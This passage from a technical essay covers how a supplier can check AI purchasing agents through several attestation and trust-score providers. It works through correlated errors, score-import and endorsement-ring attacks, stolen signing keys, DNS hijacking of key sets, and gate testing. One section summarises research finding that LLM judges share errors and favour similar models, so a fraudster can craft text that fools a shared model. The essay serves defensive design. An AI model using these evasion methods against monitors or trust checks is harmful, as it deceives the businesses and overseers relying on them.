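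The supplier can restore some independence by requiring the other providers to sign the agent's key as well as its name. If B's decision contains Kg but the agent contacting the supplier used Kx, the supplier will see the mismatch. This works only if B learned the key directly from the buyer. If B copied it from A, both decisions would contain Kx.

The earlier rules linking the wallet to the challenge and the registry entry would also stop X, which doesn't control G's wallet. For a returning customer, the supplier can compare the key with the one from previous orders and phone the buyer if it has changed. It should call the phone number it already has on file, because the fraudster may have supplied the number on the new order.

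### When two providers make the same mistake

Suppose two providers each accept a bad agent with probability p, and their errors have correlation r. The probability that both accept it is

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.3, this gives

0.1² + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.037

So the two providers together miss 3.7% of bad agents, instead of the 1% that independence would imply.

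| Correlation | Both providers miss a bad agent | If the first misses it, the second does too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 1, the second provider adds nothing. Correlation has a small benefit for an AND gate, because the providers also tend to refuse the same good agents. If each provider refuses 5% of good agents, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the share refused by at least one from 9.75% to 8.3%.

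More providers don't solve the problem if they all share the same weakness. Suppose 3% of bad agents have a false record in a registry that every provider trusts, and the providers otherwise err independently. Each still misses 10% overall. An AND gate would let through:

| Providers | If errors are independent | If all trust the false record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
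| 9 | 0.0000001% | 3.00% |

Paying for more providers after the second gets the supplier almost nothing. It would do better to find one provider that doesn't use the registry. The skill scanners discussed earlier probably have a milder form of this problem.

### Independent programmers, similar failures

Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining their outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, all from the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

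Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions were reliable, failing about 700 times each on average, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. In the two worst cases, eight of the 27 versions failed at once.

The published counts also show what a 2-of-3 vote would have achieved with three versions chosen at random:

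| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version | About 700 |
| 2-of-3 vote, if failures were independent | About 1 |
| 2-of-3 vote, actual | About 37 |

Voting reduced failures by a factor of 19, but it would have reduced them by a factor of more than 600 if the failures had been independent. Some of the shared failures came from inputs that were hard to handle correctly. Critics objected that professional teams might have done better than students. Even so, a supplier has little reason to treat providers as independent just because different companies wrote their software.

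Attestation providers also deliberately share specifications. kenneives reports that eight implementations of AgentGraph's format produced identical bytes on common test cases. This is good evidence that they can read each other's data, but an error in the specification or the test cases would affect all eight.

### Language models that err alike

Several providers use language models to judge agents, their code or their reasoning. ThoughtProof uses several models, which helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

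*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

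Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that a model used as a judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself. A provider's judge may therefore overlook an agent's errors if the judge and the agent use similar models.

Both studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced, and neither measured trust scores. The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the correlation r in the formula above. Still, a supplier that replaces one provider's model with a better one from another company shouldn't assume that the errors have become independent.

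Deliberate attacks can make shared errors more common. If two providers use the same model, a fraudster can search for a text that fools it and then present that text to both. The mistakes the providers share on ordinary questions would not show how well such a text works.

Several providers may also end up with the same bug if they have the same model write their software. The contribution by kenneives carries a note that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, generated it.

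### Scores that feed other scores

Some providers use one another's results. In the mapping file by kenneives, AgentGraph leaves judgments of behaviour to the Dominion Observatory. A supplier that followed AgentGraph's reference and also queried the Observatory directly would receive the same judgment twice. APS can take MolTrust credentials as input, and MolTrust lets agents import outside scores.

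Importing can reduce the number of providers an attacker has to compromise. Suppose D gives its own evidence a weight of 1 and an imported score from C a weight of 0.3, the weight that MolTrust uses for outside scores. D's evidence puts the agent at 76, and an honest C would give it 50. D's score is then

(76 + 0.3 × 50) / 1.3 = 70

D is favourable only from 80, so it objects. If an attacker controls C and signs a score of 100, D's score becomes

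(76 + 0.3 × 100) / 1.3 = 81.5

Now both C and D are favourable, so the agent satisfies the 2-of-3 rule even though the attacker compromised only one provider. If the attacker had made C give a low score to a good agent, D's score would have fallen as well.

Two providers can also depend on the same raw data without using each other's scores. They may read a blockchain through the same company's servers, or use the same public reviews. The fake reviews in ERC-8004 registries, for example, can mislead every provider that relies on reviews from those registries.

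The endorsements behind a single score can have one source too. MolTrust withholds an agent's score until three other agents have endorsed it. Suppose a fraudster creates four agents that all endorse one another at full strength in one field. Each then has the three endorsers it needs. If s is the score of each agent and no other bonus applies, MolTrust's formula gives

s = 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × s + 0.1 × 5, so s = 86.4

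That is an A. MolTrust subtracts points when the overlap between two agents' sets of endorsers is above 0.7, but the overlap here is only 0.5. Agent 1's endorsers are agents 2, 3 and 4, and agent 2's are agents 1, 3 and 4, so they share two endorsers out of four. A ring would need at least seven agents to trigger the penalty.

MolTrust relies partly on fees, such as 5 dollars per credential. At that price, four identity credentials and twelve endorsements would cost 80 dollars, far less than the 3,400 dollars the supplier loses on a bad order. The ring might need an outside endorsement to get started, because the specification doesn't explain how to score an agent whose endorsers have no scores yet. MolTrust calls its penalty a lightweight signal and acknowledges that a patient attacker with enough money can build a convincing group.

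The same tactic works with providers, since an attacker could easily create three new ones that only appear independent. Whoever maintains the supplier's fixed list should therefore ask who owns each new provider and where its data comes from.

### Counting groups instead of providers

The supplier can ask each provider a few questions and record the answers:

| Provider | Main evidence | Language model | Imports scores from |
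|---|---|---|---|
| C | Prepaid purchases | None | None |
| D | Invoices | Model X | C |
| E | Public reviews | Model X | None |

In this invented example, D uses C's scores, and D and E use the same model. The supplier has three providers, but only C and E are clearly independent of each other. It could ask D for a score that excludes C's contribution. The only remaining concern would then be the model D and E share.

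A simple rule is to treat providers that share an important source as one group and count only one favourable answer per group. If C and D form one group and E another, the supplier would need approval from both groups. It would refuse more good agents, but one false score from C could no longer count twice.

MolTrust has designed a similar rule for deciding when its own system may start blocking actions. It would require 101 relying parties spread over at least four clusters, with no party holding more than 10% of the votes and no cluster more than 33%. The company has not activated it. Such limits work only if somebody identifies the clusters correctly, and an attacker will try to make related parties look unrelated.

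### An auditor as a shared source

Security certificates from an outside auditor give a supplier less assurance when the same firm certified all the providers, because one mistake in that firm's methods could affect every certificate.

Delve, an American start-up, uses AI to help companies obtain security and privacy certifications. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that a former client, writing under a pseudonym, accused Delve of producing fake compliance reports. The client also alleged that auditors presented as American were fronts for foreign firms that sold certificates with little checking. Delve's founders deny the allegations and call them a smear campaign. Y Combinator, which had backed the company, removed Delve from its directory. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026)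 also mentions allegations that Delve cut corners.

The newspapers confirm only that the accusations exist. Even before anyone established whether they were true, a relying party would have to find out which of its providers had used Delve. That could be difficult, because a certificate from an audit firm may not show who prepared the evidence.

LiteLLM, whose software millions of developers use to connect applications to language models, was a customer of Delve. It had obtained two certifications with Delve's help, according to Digital Today, which relays a TechCrunch report. In March 2026, malware that steals passwords and keys hit the open-source version of LiteLLM's software. The report does not show that better audits would have prevented this. But software like LiteLLM can itself be a shared source. Several providers might use it to reach their models, and they could then lose their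 keys at about the same time.

### DigiNotar and public logs

The best-known example of a compromised provider comes from the certificate system for secure websites. A browser accepts a website's certificate if any one of the many certificate authorities on its list has signed it, which makes the system an OR gate. An attacker needs to compromise only one authority to impersonate any website.

In July 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created at least 531 false certificates, according to the *Black Tulip* reports (2011 and 2012) by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated. Somebody used one of them, which covered Google's websites, to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had passed its audits, but one username and password opened all of its separate servers for issuing different kinds of certificates.

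DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, without telling the public. It missed the one for Google, which came to light in late August when a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities Google used, so it rejected the certificate, which other browsers accepted. Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

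Google engineers then developed public certificate logs, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) describe in *Certificate Transparency*. A log works as follows:

1. A certificate authority submits each certificate to the log, which returns a signed promise to include it.
2. The log combines the hashes of all its certificates in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. It signs this last hash.
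3. Anyone can check that a certificate is in the log by recomputing one path to the last hash. For a million certificates, this takes about 20 hashes.
4. Anyone can also check that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older version, so the operator can't quietly delete an entry.
5. Website owners watch the log for certificates that they didn't request.

Chrome requires proof of logging for certificates issued since the end of April 2018. Logging makes a false certificate visible, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. In 2015, Google found through the logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

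Logs would help detect providers that tell different parties different things. If C had to log every score, the supplier could look up what C had told the bank. The log's operator could still show different logs to two parties, so the two parties would also need to compare the signed final hashes of the logs they were shown.

For agents, logs would work best with identity proofs. The owner of agent G knows G's key and would recognise a logged statement that gives G the key Kx as false. An owner would also notice if their agent were falsely flagged. But nobody outside the provider is sure to notice a false score of 95, because the agent's owner is happy with a high score.

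A complete public log would also expose which buyers deal with which suppliers. MolTrust avoids this by recording only the type of event and a hash on a blockchain, without the agent's name. G's owner therefore couldn't search the entries for false statements about G the way a website owner can search for false certificates. MolTrust requires entries for confirmed violations and recommends them for new agents, but leaves them optional for trust scores and credentials.

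### Revoking a stolen key

Attestations signed with an old key remain genuine if the provider replaced the key as a routine precaution. But if a thief has copied the key, nobody can tell from a signature whether the provider or the thief made it. The date in the signed text doesn't help, because the signer writes it, so a thief who takes a key in November can sign an attestation dated October.

Cancelling individual attestations isn't enough. DigiNotar's records did not include all the false certificates, so it couldn't revoke each one. It had to change its status service to treat any unknown certificate as revoked.

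MolTrust's revocation system has similar gaps. Relying parties look up each credential by number, and the specification doesn't specify what the registry should return for a number it has never issued. Some credentials instead refer to a position in a list of valid and revoked credentials, so someone with the issuer's stolen key could give a forged credential the position of a genuine, unrevoked one. In a mandate, the address for checking revocation is part of the text the issuer signs, so a forger could name their own server, which would always return "not revoked". The supplier should take the address from its own settings, as it does for key sets.

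The specification handles agents' keys more directly. An agent that changes its key keeps the old one in its identity document, marked as revoked, with a date, and relying parties must refuse a challenge signed with it. "Key compromise" is a listed reason for revoking a credential. Relying parties should refuse a credential when the revocation service doesn't answer, and may reuse an answer for up to 300 seconds. If the provider revokes a credential at 12:00:00, a supplier that checked a second earlier could accept it until 12:04:59.

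Those five minutes matter less than the time it takes to discover a theft. The false Google certificate circulated for about seven weeks, and every status check in that time gave a favourable answer.

Since 25 September 2026, InsumerAPI's specification has instead ruled out ever removing keys from its key set. Before that, an old key was to stay only until the attestations signed with it had expired. The new rule lets anyone who has kept an attestation as a record check it years later. InsumerAPI points out that an attestation is still valid for only 30 minutes, after which software will reject it.

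That is true of honest attestations, but a thief with an old key can sign a new one with the current time. The key is still in the published file, the signature verifies, and the expiry is within 30 minutes. The key entries that the specification describes have no field for marking a key as stolen, and it seems to give no procedure for that case. The supplier therefore needs its own list of blocked keys and two different rules:

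```
for a new decision:
    accept the key only if it is in the provider's key set
    and not on the supplier's list of blocked keys

for an old record signed with a blocked key:
    rely on it only if the supplier's own records show
    that it arrived before the earliest possible theft
```

The second rule uses the supplier's clock, which the thief doesn't control. A public log could provide the same kind of evidence for attestations that the supplier didn't receive itself.

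Blocking one key name may also not be enough. InsumerAPI uses a single private key under three names, two for attestations and one for wallet profiles, so the supplier would have to block all three. Since September, the company has usually added a second signature made with a different key, of a type meant to resist quantum computers. Checking this second signature is optional, and software simply reports it as absent if it is missing. If the supplier required both signatures, creating an AND gate inside one provider, a thief would need both keys. This helps only if the same break-in doesn't expose both.

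### Removing the provider

When the supplier learns of a theft, it should block the affected keys at once and treat the provider's attestations as "no answer". If that provider is C, the existing gate works unchanged. It accepts an agent if D and E are both favourable and refers the order to a person if they disagree. With the earlier error rates, about 95 of every 1,000 good orders would go to a person, which is roughly 16 hours of work.

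The supplier shouldn't avoid this work by lowering the requirement to one favourable score, because that would accept 19% of bad agents, the same share as when C was approving everyone.

Removing provider A is harder, because no other provider confirms identity and the gate would refuse every order. The supplier can prepare by testing a second identity provider in advance and keeping it switched off until it is needed. If both were always on and the gate accepted either one, an attacker would have two targets instead of one.

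Browser makers faced the same problem in 2011. The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its own websites, so Microsoft delayed the update that would reject them by about a week in the Netherlands to give officials time to replace them. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates in stages during 2018, because Symantec had issued certificates carelessly but had not had a key stolen. A supplier can reasonably allow a similar delay when a provider has been careless, but not when a thief is still signing attestations.

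### Rechecking past acceptances

The supplier also has to find the orders it accepted because of false answers. It starts from the earliest date the theft could have happened, not the date the provider noticed it. For each order since then, it reruns the gate without C's answer.

Suppose C had been approving everyone during 1,000 orders, 20 of them bad, under the 2-of-3 rule and with D and E still making independent errors:

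| | Good orders | Bad orders |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 980 | 20 |
| Accepted | 978 | 3.8 |
| Accepted only because of C | 93 | 3.6 |

The supplier would have to examine about 97 orders, a tenth of those it accepted, and would find almost all the bad ones among them. It can narrow the search this way only if it saved each provider's original attestation. If it saved only "accepted", it would have to examine all 982 accepted orders.

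The supplier can stop orders that haven't left the warehouse and ask for payment. For orders already shipped, it can contact the buyers and stop offering them credit until they reply. If provider A was compromised, rerunning the gate on the saved answers isn't enough, because the supplier may have looked up the other answers under a false name. It would need to use contacts it already had to confirm every buyer since the theft.

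Other providers must recheck their work too. If D imported scores from C, the supplier needs new scores from D that exclude C's. MolTrust's specification reduces the weight of imported scores only gradually and doesn't describe how to withdraw all the scores from a compromised source. A false score could therefore affect an agent's grade for months.

### Replacing the provider

LiteLLM responded similarly to the allegations against Delve. According to Digital Today, it ended the relationship and said it would seek certification again through another company. Delve offered all its customers free retests and new audits, but a customer that doubted the first audit would have reason to prefer an auditor Delve had not chosen.

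The supplier should likewise check that a replacement for C doesn't share C's weakness. If thieves got C's key by breaking into a company that stores keys for many providers, a new provider that uses the same company may already be compromised. If false reviews deceived C, they will also deceive a replacement that reads them.

A new provider also has no record showing what its scores predict for the supplier's orders. The supplier could record the new scores without using them until it has enough results to calibrate them, and continue to rely on D and E in the meantime. To return, C needs a new key, an explanation of how it lost the old one, and the same trial period as any other new provider.

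## Testing a gate before relying on it

The supplier's gate now has rules for old attestations, wrong subjects, disagreements and stolen keys, but a programming mistake could disable any of them without anyone noticing. Several projects publish conformance tests, which are sample inputs with the results that correct software should produce. Most of these check only that different programs read and write a format the same way, so the supplier also has to test whether its own gate refuses what it should.

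### Ten programs that produce the same bytes

AgentGraph maintains the Composable Trust Evidence Format (CTEF) for signed statements about agents. CTEF uses RFC 8785, a standard that fixes how software writes JSON data, so that differences in spacing or field order don't break genuine signatures. Programs that follow the standard should produce identical bytes, and so identical hashes, from the same data.

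The release notes for AgentGraph's *CTEF v0.3.1*, from 30 April 2026, list five implementations that matched on the format's test cases, and *CTEF v0.3.2* lists ten. AgentGraph also reports running five general-purpose libraries, each in a different programming language, on 53 inputs, and all 265 results matched. These results are good evidence that the ten programs serialise data alike, but they don't show that the programs' judgements agree or are right.

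HiveTrust (2026) republished the four test cases from version 0.3.1. One is a security attestation with a trust score of 66 and a grade of B, and a program passes by reproducing its bytes and hash, whatever the score. The sample has no signature and expired a week before the release, yet its expected result is "pass", so the case doesn't test whether a program checks signatures or dates. Two of the other cases require a refusal. In one, an identity claim contains fields about delegated authority, and in the other, an agent combines two permissions that have nothing in common.

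Matching results also apply only to the kinds of data that somebody has tested. In March, ArkForge (2026) reported that its live service, which certifies what agents have done, passed all six test cases in its own specification. But according to AgentGraph, one of ArkForge's signed verdicts failed under three otherwise correct implementations of CTEF. A signature can't cover itself, so software has to remove it before computing the signed bytes. ArkForge's verdict contained other signed objects, and version 0.3.2 now requires software to remove their signatures too.

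Two formats can both follow RFC 8785 and still produce signatures over different data for the same input. CTEF keeps empty fields. *ATP-Test-Vectors* (Bates, 2026) describes a format, ATP, that omits them. Given `{"a":1,"b":null}`, a CTEF signature covers the whole object, while an ATP signature covers only `{"a":1}`. A supplier that used one program for both formats would reject genuine attestations.

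AgentGraph calls the byte-matching problem solved but lists "semantic divergence", where two programs agree on the bytes but interpret them differently, as still open.

### Placeholders in the test results

The verifier in *a2a-trust-header* passed all nine cases. Six came from APS, and the other three were the MolTrust placeholders, signed with a test key that anyone can derive by following the documentation. MolTrust doesn't seem to have replaced the placeholders yet, so the result shows that the verifier can read APS's data and APS's guess at MolTrust's data.

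The verifier's code would also be unsafe as a gate. It uses the public key supplied with the signature, so it accepts a valid signature from anyone. It counts failed signatures but not missing ones, so an unsigned header that names MolTrust as its issuer gets "pass" if its five fields have the right form. The project leaves policy to relying parties, and these flaws matter little in a tool for comparing formats, but they would be serious if a supplier copied the code into its gate.

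Placeholders appear in other test suites too. ScopeBlind's *agent-governance-testvectors* tests signed receipts for policy decisions. ScopeBlind says four implementations produce receipts in this format, but at the end of May only one of the four had a working program for running the tests.

*AgentID + APS Interop Test Vectors* sets out joint tests for attestations about an agent's identity, authority, actions and code safety. The attestations come from different providers, so the tests have to establish that they belong together.

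### Checking that several parties' records fit together

Suppose the supplier and the buyer dispute an order, and an auditor who trusts neither receives records from both. *Agent Accountability Conformance* (Mih, 2026), an Internet-Draft from July, addresses how such an outsider can establish that the records are consistent and support the stated conclusion. A companion draft, *Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026), separates the questions that the records are used to answer, such as whether the agent was permitted to act and which person authorised the action.

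Mih works through an example with two records. One says that agent-7 may perform an action and gives the verdict `granted`. The other says that agent-7 completed it, and contains a hash of the first. The auditor's software does the following:

1. It recomputes the hash of the permission record and compares it with the one in the action record.
2. It checks each record by the rules of that record's own format.
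3. It translates the verdicts using fixed lists, in which `granted` becomes `authorized` and `completed` becomes `executed`.
4. It checks that both records name the same agent.
5. It accepts the pair only if every check succeeds and the translated verdicts are `authorized` and `executed`.

In one of Mih's test cases, the permission record contains `approved` instead of `granted`. The software must refuse and report the unknown word because `approved` isn't on the list, even though a programmer might assume the two words mean the same thing. The tester then changes only that word to `granted`. If the software still refuses, something else caused the original refusal, and the test didn't show that the software refuses because of an unknown word.

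People still have to write the lists and decide what counts as "the same agent". After that, two correct programs with the same inputs must give the same answer, and neither may rely on a language model's judgment during the check. Mih reports a trial in which two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of shared test cases, partly because of an assumption neither side had stated.

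The method tests consistency, so two providers that copied the same false payment record would pass. The draft is also a first version by one person, and a later revision is meant to define the format for stating what a set of records must contain.

### A fault test for the supplier's gate

In April, *test-vectors* (MoltyCel, 2026) proposed five test cases from MolTrust for delegated authority. The supplier can borrow their design. Each case gives an expected outcome and, for a failure, the reason. For example, if an agent with seven days' authority grants another agent 30 days, the expected result is `INVALID` with the reason `VALIDITY_ESCALATION`. Only one of the five cases is valid, so software that refused everything would get four out of five if the test didn't also check the reasons.

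The supplier's test starts from a good order. Provider A confirms the agent's identity, B permits the order, and C, D and E give favourable scores of 82, 85 and 65. The tester then introduces one fault at a time. The expected decisions come from the supplier's decision table.

| Fault | What the tester does | Expected decision | Expected reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends the good order unchanged | Accept | None |
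| Expired entry | Sends a permit from B that expired a minute ago | Hold and ask again, then refuse | Permission expired |
| Missing entry | Removes the identity proof | Hold and ask again, then refuse | Identity missing |
| Signed refusal | Sends a genuine "deny" from B | Refuse | Permission denied |
| Wrong subject | Replaces C's and D's scores with genuine scores for another agent | Refer to a person | C and D describe another agent |
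| Unknown signer | Signs an identity proof with a newly created key | Hold and ask again, then refuse | Identity provider not on the list |
| Retired key | Signs a permit with a key that B withdrew yesterday | Hold and ask again, then refuse | Key withdrawn |
| Provider offline | Blocks the connection to E | Accept | E did not answer |
| Contradictory verdicts | Keeps C's and D's good scores and adds a flag from E | Refer to a person | E flagged the agent |

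After each refusal or referral, the tester should undo the fault and confirm that the gate accepts the order again. The tester should also try the faults on different providers. The goods should ship when E is offline, but the order has to wait when B is offline.

The earlier `check_bundle` function would report both an unknown signer and a retired key as "not verified". More specific reasons would help, since an unknown signer suggests an impostor and a retired key may be a provider's mistake. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) links to a tool that cites the clause behind each refusal for its own format.

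The test of the retired key should also check when the gate stops accepting it. If the supplier keeps a copy of B's key set for an hour, as the March bundle format recommends, the gate may accept a key for up to an hour after B removes it. The gate should immediately reject any key on the supplier's own blocklist.

Many of the test inputs can be real. The tester can save a permit and wait for it to expire, or ask RNWY for another agent's score. Other inputs need test keys, which must never get into the live gate's list of accepted providers. The decision table has only 27 combinations of answers, so the supplier can test every one by computer without contacting any provider.

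### Running the gate without enforcing its decisions

A gate can pass all these tests and still be impractical, perhaps because real customers' agents rarely have two trust scores. The supplier can check for this with a trial run, in which the gate records what it would have done while staff continue to make the decisions.

MolTrust has run its check for dangerous sequences of actions in this way since April 2026. The check compares a new action with an earlier one:

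R = max(0, Φ(new) − Φ(earlier)) × overlap

Φ measures how hard an action is to undo, with 1.0 for deleting and 0.6 for writing. The overlap measures how much of their file paths the two actions share. The check returns SAFE below 0.3, WARN from 0.3 and BLOCK from 0.7. In MolTrust's example of deleting a backup and exporting the data, the paths overlap by 0.667, so the formula gives:

| Sequence | R | Verdict |
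|---|---|---|
| Delete, then write (data loss) | max(0, 0.6 − 1.0) × 0.667 = 0 | SAFE |
| Write, then delete (safe) | (1.0 − 0.6) × 0.667 = 0.27 | SAFE |

The formula misses the dangerous sequence and gives the safe one a higher value. MolTrust adds a special rule for deleting something the agent has just read or written, but that could only raise the safe sequence's value further. The live software may differ from the printed formula. If it doesn't, a single test with a known answer would expose the mistake, preferably before the check can block anything.

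A trial run also gives the supplier calibration data it lacks, because staff will accept some orders that the gate would have refused, and the supplier can see how they turn out. The supplier should keep its existing credit checks during the trial. Without any checks, if 2% of 1,000 orders were bad, it would accept 20 bad orders, at a cost of 68,000 dollars.

Fraudsters have no reason to work around a gate that doesn't stop anything, so they may behave differently once the supplier enforces it. The supplier could therefore start by enforcing it on small orders and raise the limit as results come in.

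### Logging decisions so that someone can repeat them

If a buyer complains in March about a refusal in December, the supplier needs to know exactly what the gate saw. A log entry with only the word "refused" is useless. Each entry should contain:

- the order, the supplier's challenge and the agent's signed answer
- every attestation exactly as it arrived, including those the gate rejected
- each request that a provider failed to answer, with the time
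- the providers' key sets as the gate used them
- the versions of the gate's code, thresholds, word lists and provider list
- the decision, the row of the table that applied and every problem found
- the name and reasons of any person who decided the order
- the outcome, once the supplier knows it

Suppliers are most likely to forget the key sets and the versions. Suppose the supplier accepted an order when D's limit was 80 and D gave 82, then later raised the limit to 85. If it reruns the decision with the current limit, the acceptance will look like a mistake. For a similar reason, Mih requires signed results to identify the rules by their hash, so that two parties in a dispute can first check whether they used the same rules.

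The supplier should regularly rerun a sample of old decisions and investigate any that come out differently. Each rerun has to use the time of the original decision, because every permit will have expired since then. If a provider used a language model, the supplier should use the saved verdict and not run the model again, because it might return a different one.

The supplier can use the same log to test a new rule on last month's orders before adopting it. Microsoft mentions such replay and "what-if" tests in the design for its policy tools.

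Each log entry can include a hash of the previous one, which makes later changes visible. Microsoft offers this type of log in *AgentMesh Rust crate*, a software library in its Agent Governance Toolkit. The supplier could still rewrite the entire log and recompute every hash, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of a recent hash. The entries also contain buyers' data, which the supplier shouldn't keep forever. MolTrust recommends keeping its own records of agents' behaviour for at least 12 months, in case of disputes, and at most 60.

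### How many tests are enough

Suppose the supplier tries n bad agents and the gate accepts none. If the true rate of false acceptance is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

| Bad agents tried, none accepted | The true rate could still be as high as |
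|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the gate accepts one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the supplier would need 473 trials in total, with no other failures, to get it back below 1%.

If 2% of orders are bad, a trial run on 1,000 real orders would include only about 20 bad ones. Even if the gate caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The supplier would need 15,000 orders to see 300 bad ones. It would learn about false refusals much sooner, because about 980 of the first 1,000 orders would be good.

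The supplier can reach 300 faster by creating bad agents itself, but they have to differ in ways that matter. Sending the same expired permit 300 times counts as one trial because the software will treat it the same way each time. If the supplier uses ten methods of fraud with 30 trivial variations each, it has closer to ten trials, and the rate could be as high as 26%.

Even 300 well-chosen trials give a rate only for the mix of agents tested. A fraudster who finds a method that works will keep using it, and the gate might then accept every agent submitted that way. The supplier should therefore add each successful fraud to the fault test.

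It should also repeat the test whenever a provider or the supplier itself changes something. When InsumerAPI introduced its new signing method in June, a gate that had passed every test in May could have started rejecting genuine attestations.

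## How much central authority remains

The supplier decides whether to ship each order, but other parties influence what goes into that decision. Somebody chose the providers on its list, and somebody else defined the terms used in its rules. A party that could change the outcome for thousands of relying parties at once would have much of the power of a central authority, even if nobody had appointed it.

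| Job | What the party doing it could change | How the supplier can limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the accepted providers | Admit a dishonest provider or exclude an honest one | Edit its own copy of the list |
| Maintaining the shared vocabulary | Match a warning to a harmless word | Store the provider's original word |
| Collecting the attestations | Leave out or delay unfavourable ones | Fetch them itself |
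| Running the identity registry | Give an agent's identifier a different key | Confirm the key with the buyer |
| Running the web's names and certificates | Let an impostor replace a provider's key set | Check new keys through a second channel |

A company can give all these jobs to one team for its own agents. DataRobot's *Govern natively, federate outward, and what breaks across trust domains* recommends this, with a single control plane that issues identities and sets what each one allows. But the control plane has no authority once an agent acts in another organisation, which may not recognise its tokens. The supplier and the buyer are separate organisations, so neither can simply impose its own system on the other.

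Defining the vocabulary is the easiest of these jobs to share. In *Behavioral trust scoring for multi-agent conversations*, Michael Saleme argued that several independent programs must be able to issue, verify and dispute the same trust signal, so he wanted A2A, MCP (a protocol that connects agents to tools) or the security organisation OWASP to host the specification rather than a single scoring service. A neutral host could still make a bad change to the vocabulary, but a supplier whose rules use the providers' original words could ignore it.

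### Names and certificates on the web

The providers publish their key sets at web addresses, so they all depend on the domain name system, which tells software which machine a name refers to. An attacker could replace a provider's keys without breaking into its servers:

1. The attacker gets into the account that controls the provider's domain name and points the name at their own machine.
2. They ask a certificate authority for a certificate. The authority checks that the applicant controls the name, and the attacker's machine passes the check.
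3. They publish their own key set at the provider's usual address.
4. The supplier's software downloads it over a connection that looks secure, and then accepts the attacker's signatures.

*The Honor System Does Not Scale* points out that several systems rely on the same kind of check, including Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, and `did:web`, a type of identifier based on web addresses. It recommends also confirming by email, so that an attacker has to compromise two systems. This works only if the email address uses a different domain, because someone who controls a domain can usually redirect its email.

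The supplier could automatically accept any new key that the provider had signed with the old one, and have a person check any other change. This would stop the attack above, but not someone who had stolen the old key.

Some designs avoid domain names. Under *AGTP-TRUST*, an IETF draft from May, a governance platform can enter an agent's founding record in a public log. Anyone with access to the log can verify the agent without relying on a domain. The supplier would depend on the platform and the log's operator instead. Trujillo has certificate authorities sign the templates from which agents get their identities, which makes those authorities even more important.

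### A separate list for each relying party

If each relying party keeps its own list of providers, no outsider can force it to accept one. It can also drop a provider immediately and choose providers with experience of its kind of order. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar principle to payments by limiting a group's influence according to how much trust honest agents extend to it, however many fake identities the group contains. If the honest agents' links to a fraudster's group allowed 500 dollars in total, a thousand fake members would have to share that 500.

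The drawback is that vetting providers takes work. If vetting one takes six hours at 50 dollars an hour, vetting ten would cost 3,000 dollars. The supplier would earn that back with five good orders, but a shop that earns 5 dollars an order would need 600 orders, so it will probably copy somebody else's list.

Suppose that 10,000 shops need a list, and that whoever vets a certain dishonest provider has a 5% chance of admitting it:

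| Arrangement | Shops that accept the dishonest provider, on average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop vets providers independently | 500 | A little over 500, almost certainly |
| All copy one list, whose keeper is wrong 5% of the time | 500 | 10,000 |
| All copy one list, whose keeper is wrong 1% of the time | 100 | 10,000 |

A careful list keeper would make the shops safer on average, but the keeper's mistakes would affect all of them at once. Fraudsters would also try harder to deceive the keeper than any one shop.

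A shop that can't vet providers could combine lists the way the supplier combines scores. Suppose each of three lists independently had a 5% chance of including a dishonest provider. If the shop accepted only providers that appeared on at least two of the lists, it would accept a dishonest one 0.7% of the time. The benefit would shrink if the list keepers copied one another.

### Federations and accreditors

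OpenID Federation, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, lets an organisation vouch for others so that relying parties don't each have to list them. The organisation at the top, called a trust anchor, signs a statement for each member, containing that member's key. A member can be an intermediate body that signs statements for its own members. To check a provider it hasn't seen before, the supplier's software follows the signed statements upwards until it reaches an anchor the supplier accepts.

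The supplier then needs to store only the anchor's key. It can start using a new provider without changing its settings, and the anchor can remove a bad provider for everyone. A member can also publish its attestation keys inside the signed chain, so an attacker who took over its domain name could not replace them.

However, the anchor now decides who counts as a provider. The supplier could accept several anchors, but if it accepted any provider that one of them had admitted, the least careful anchor would set the standard. Membership shows that a provider met the federation's rules, but not that its scores predict unpaid invoices.

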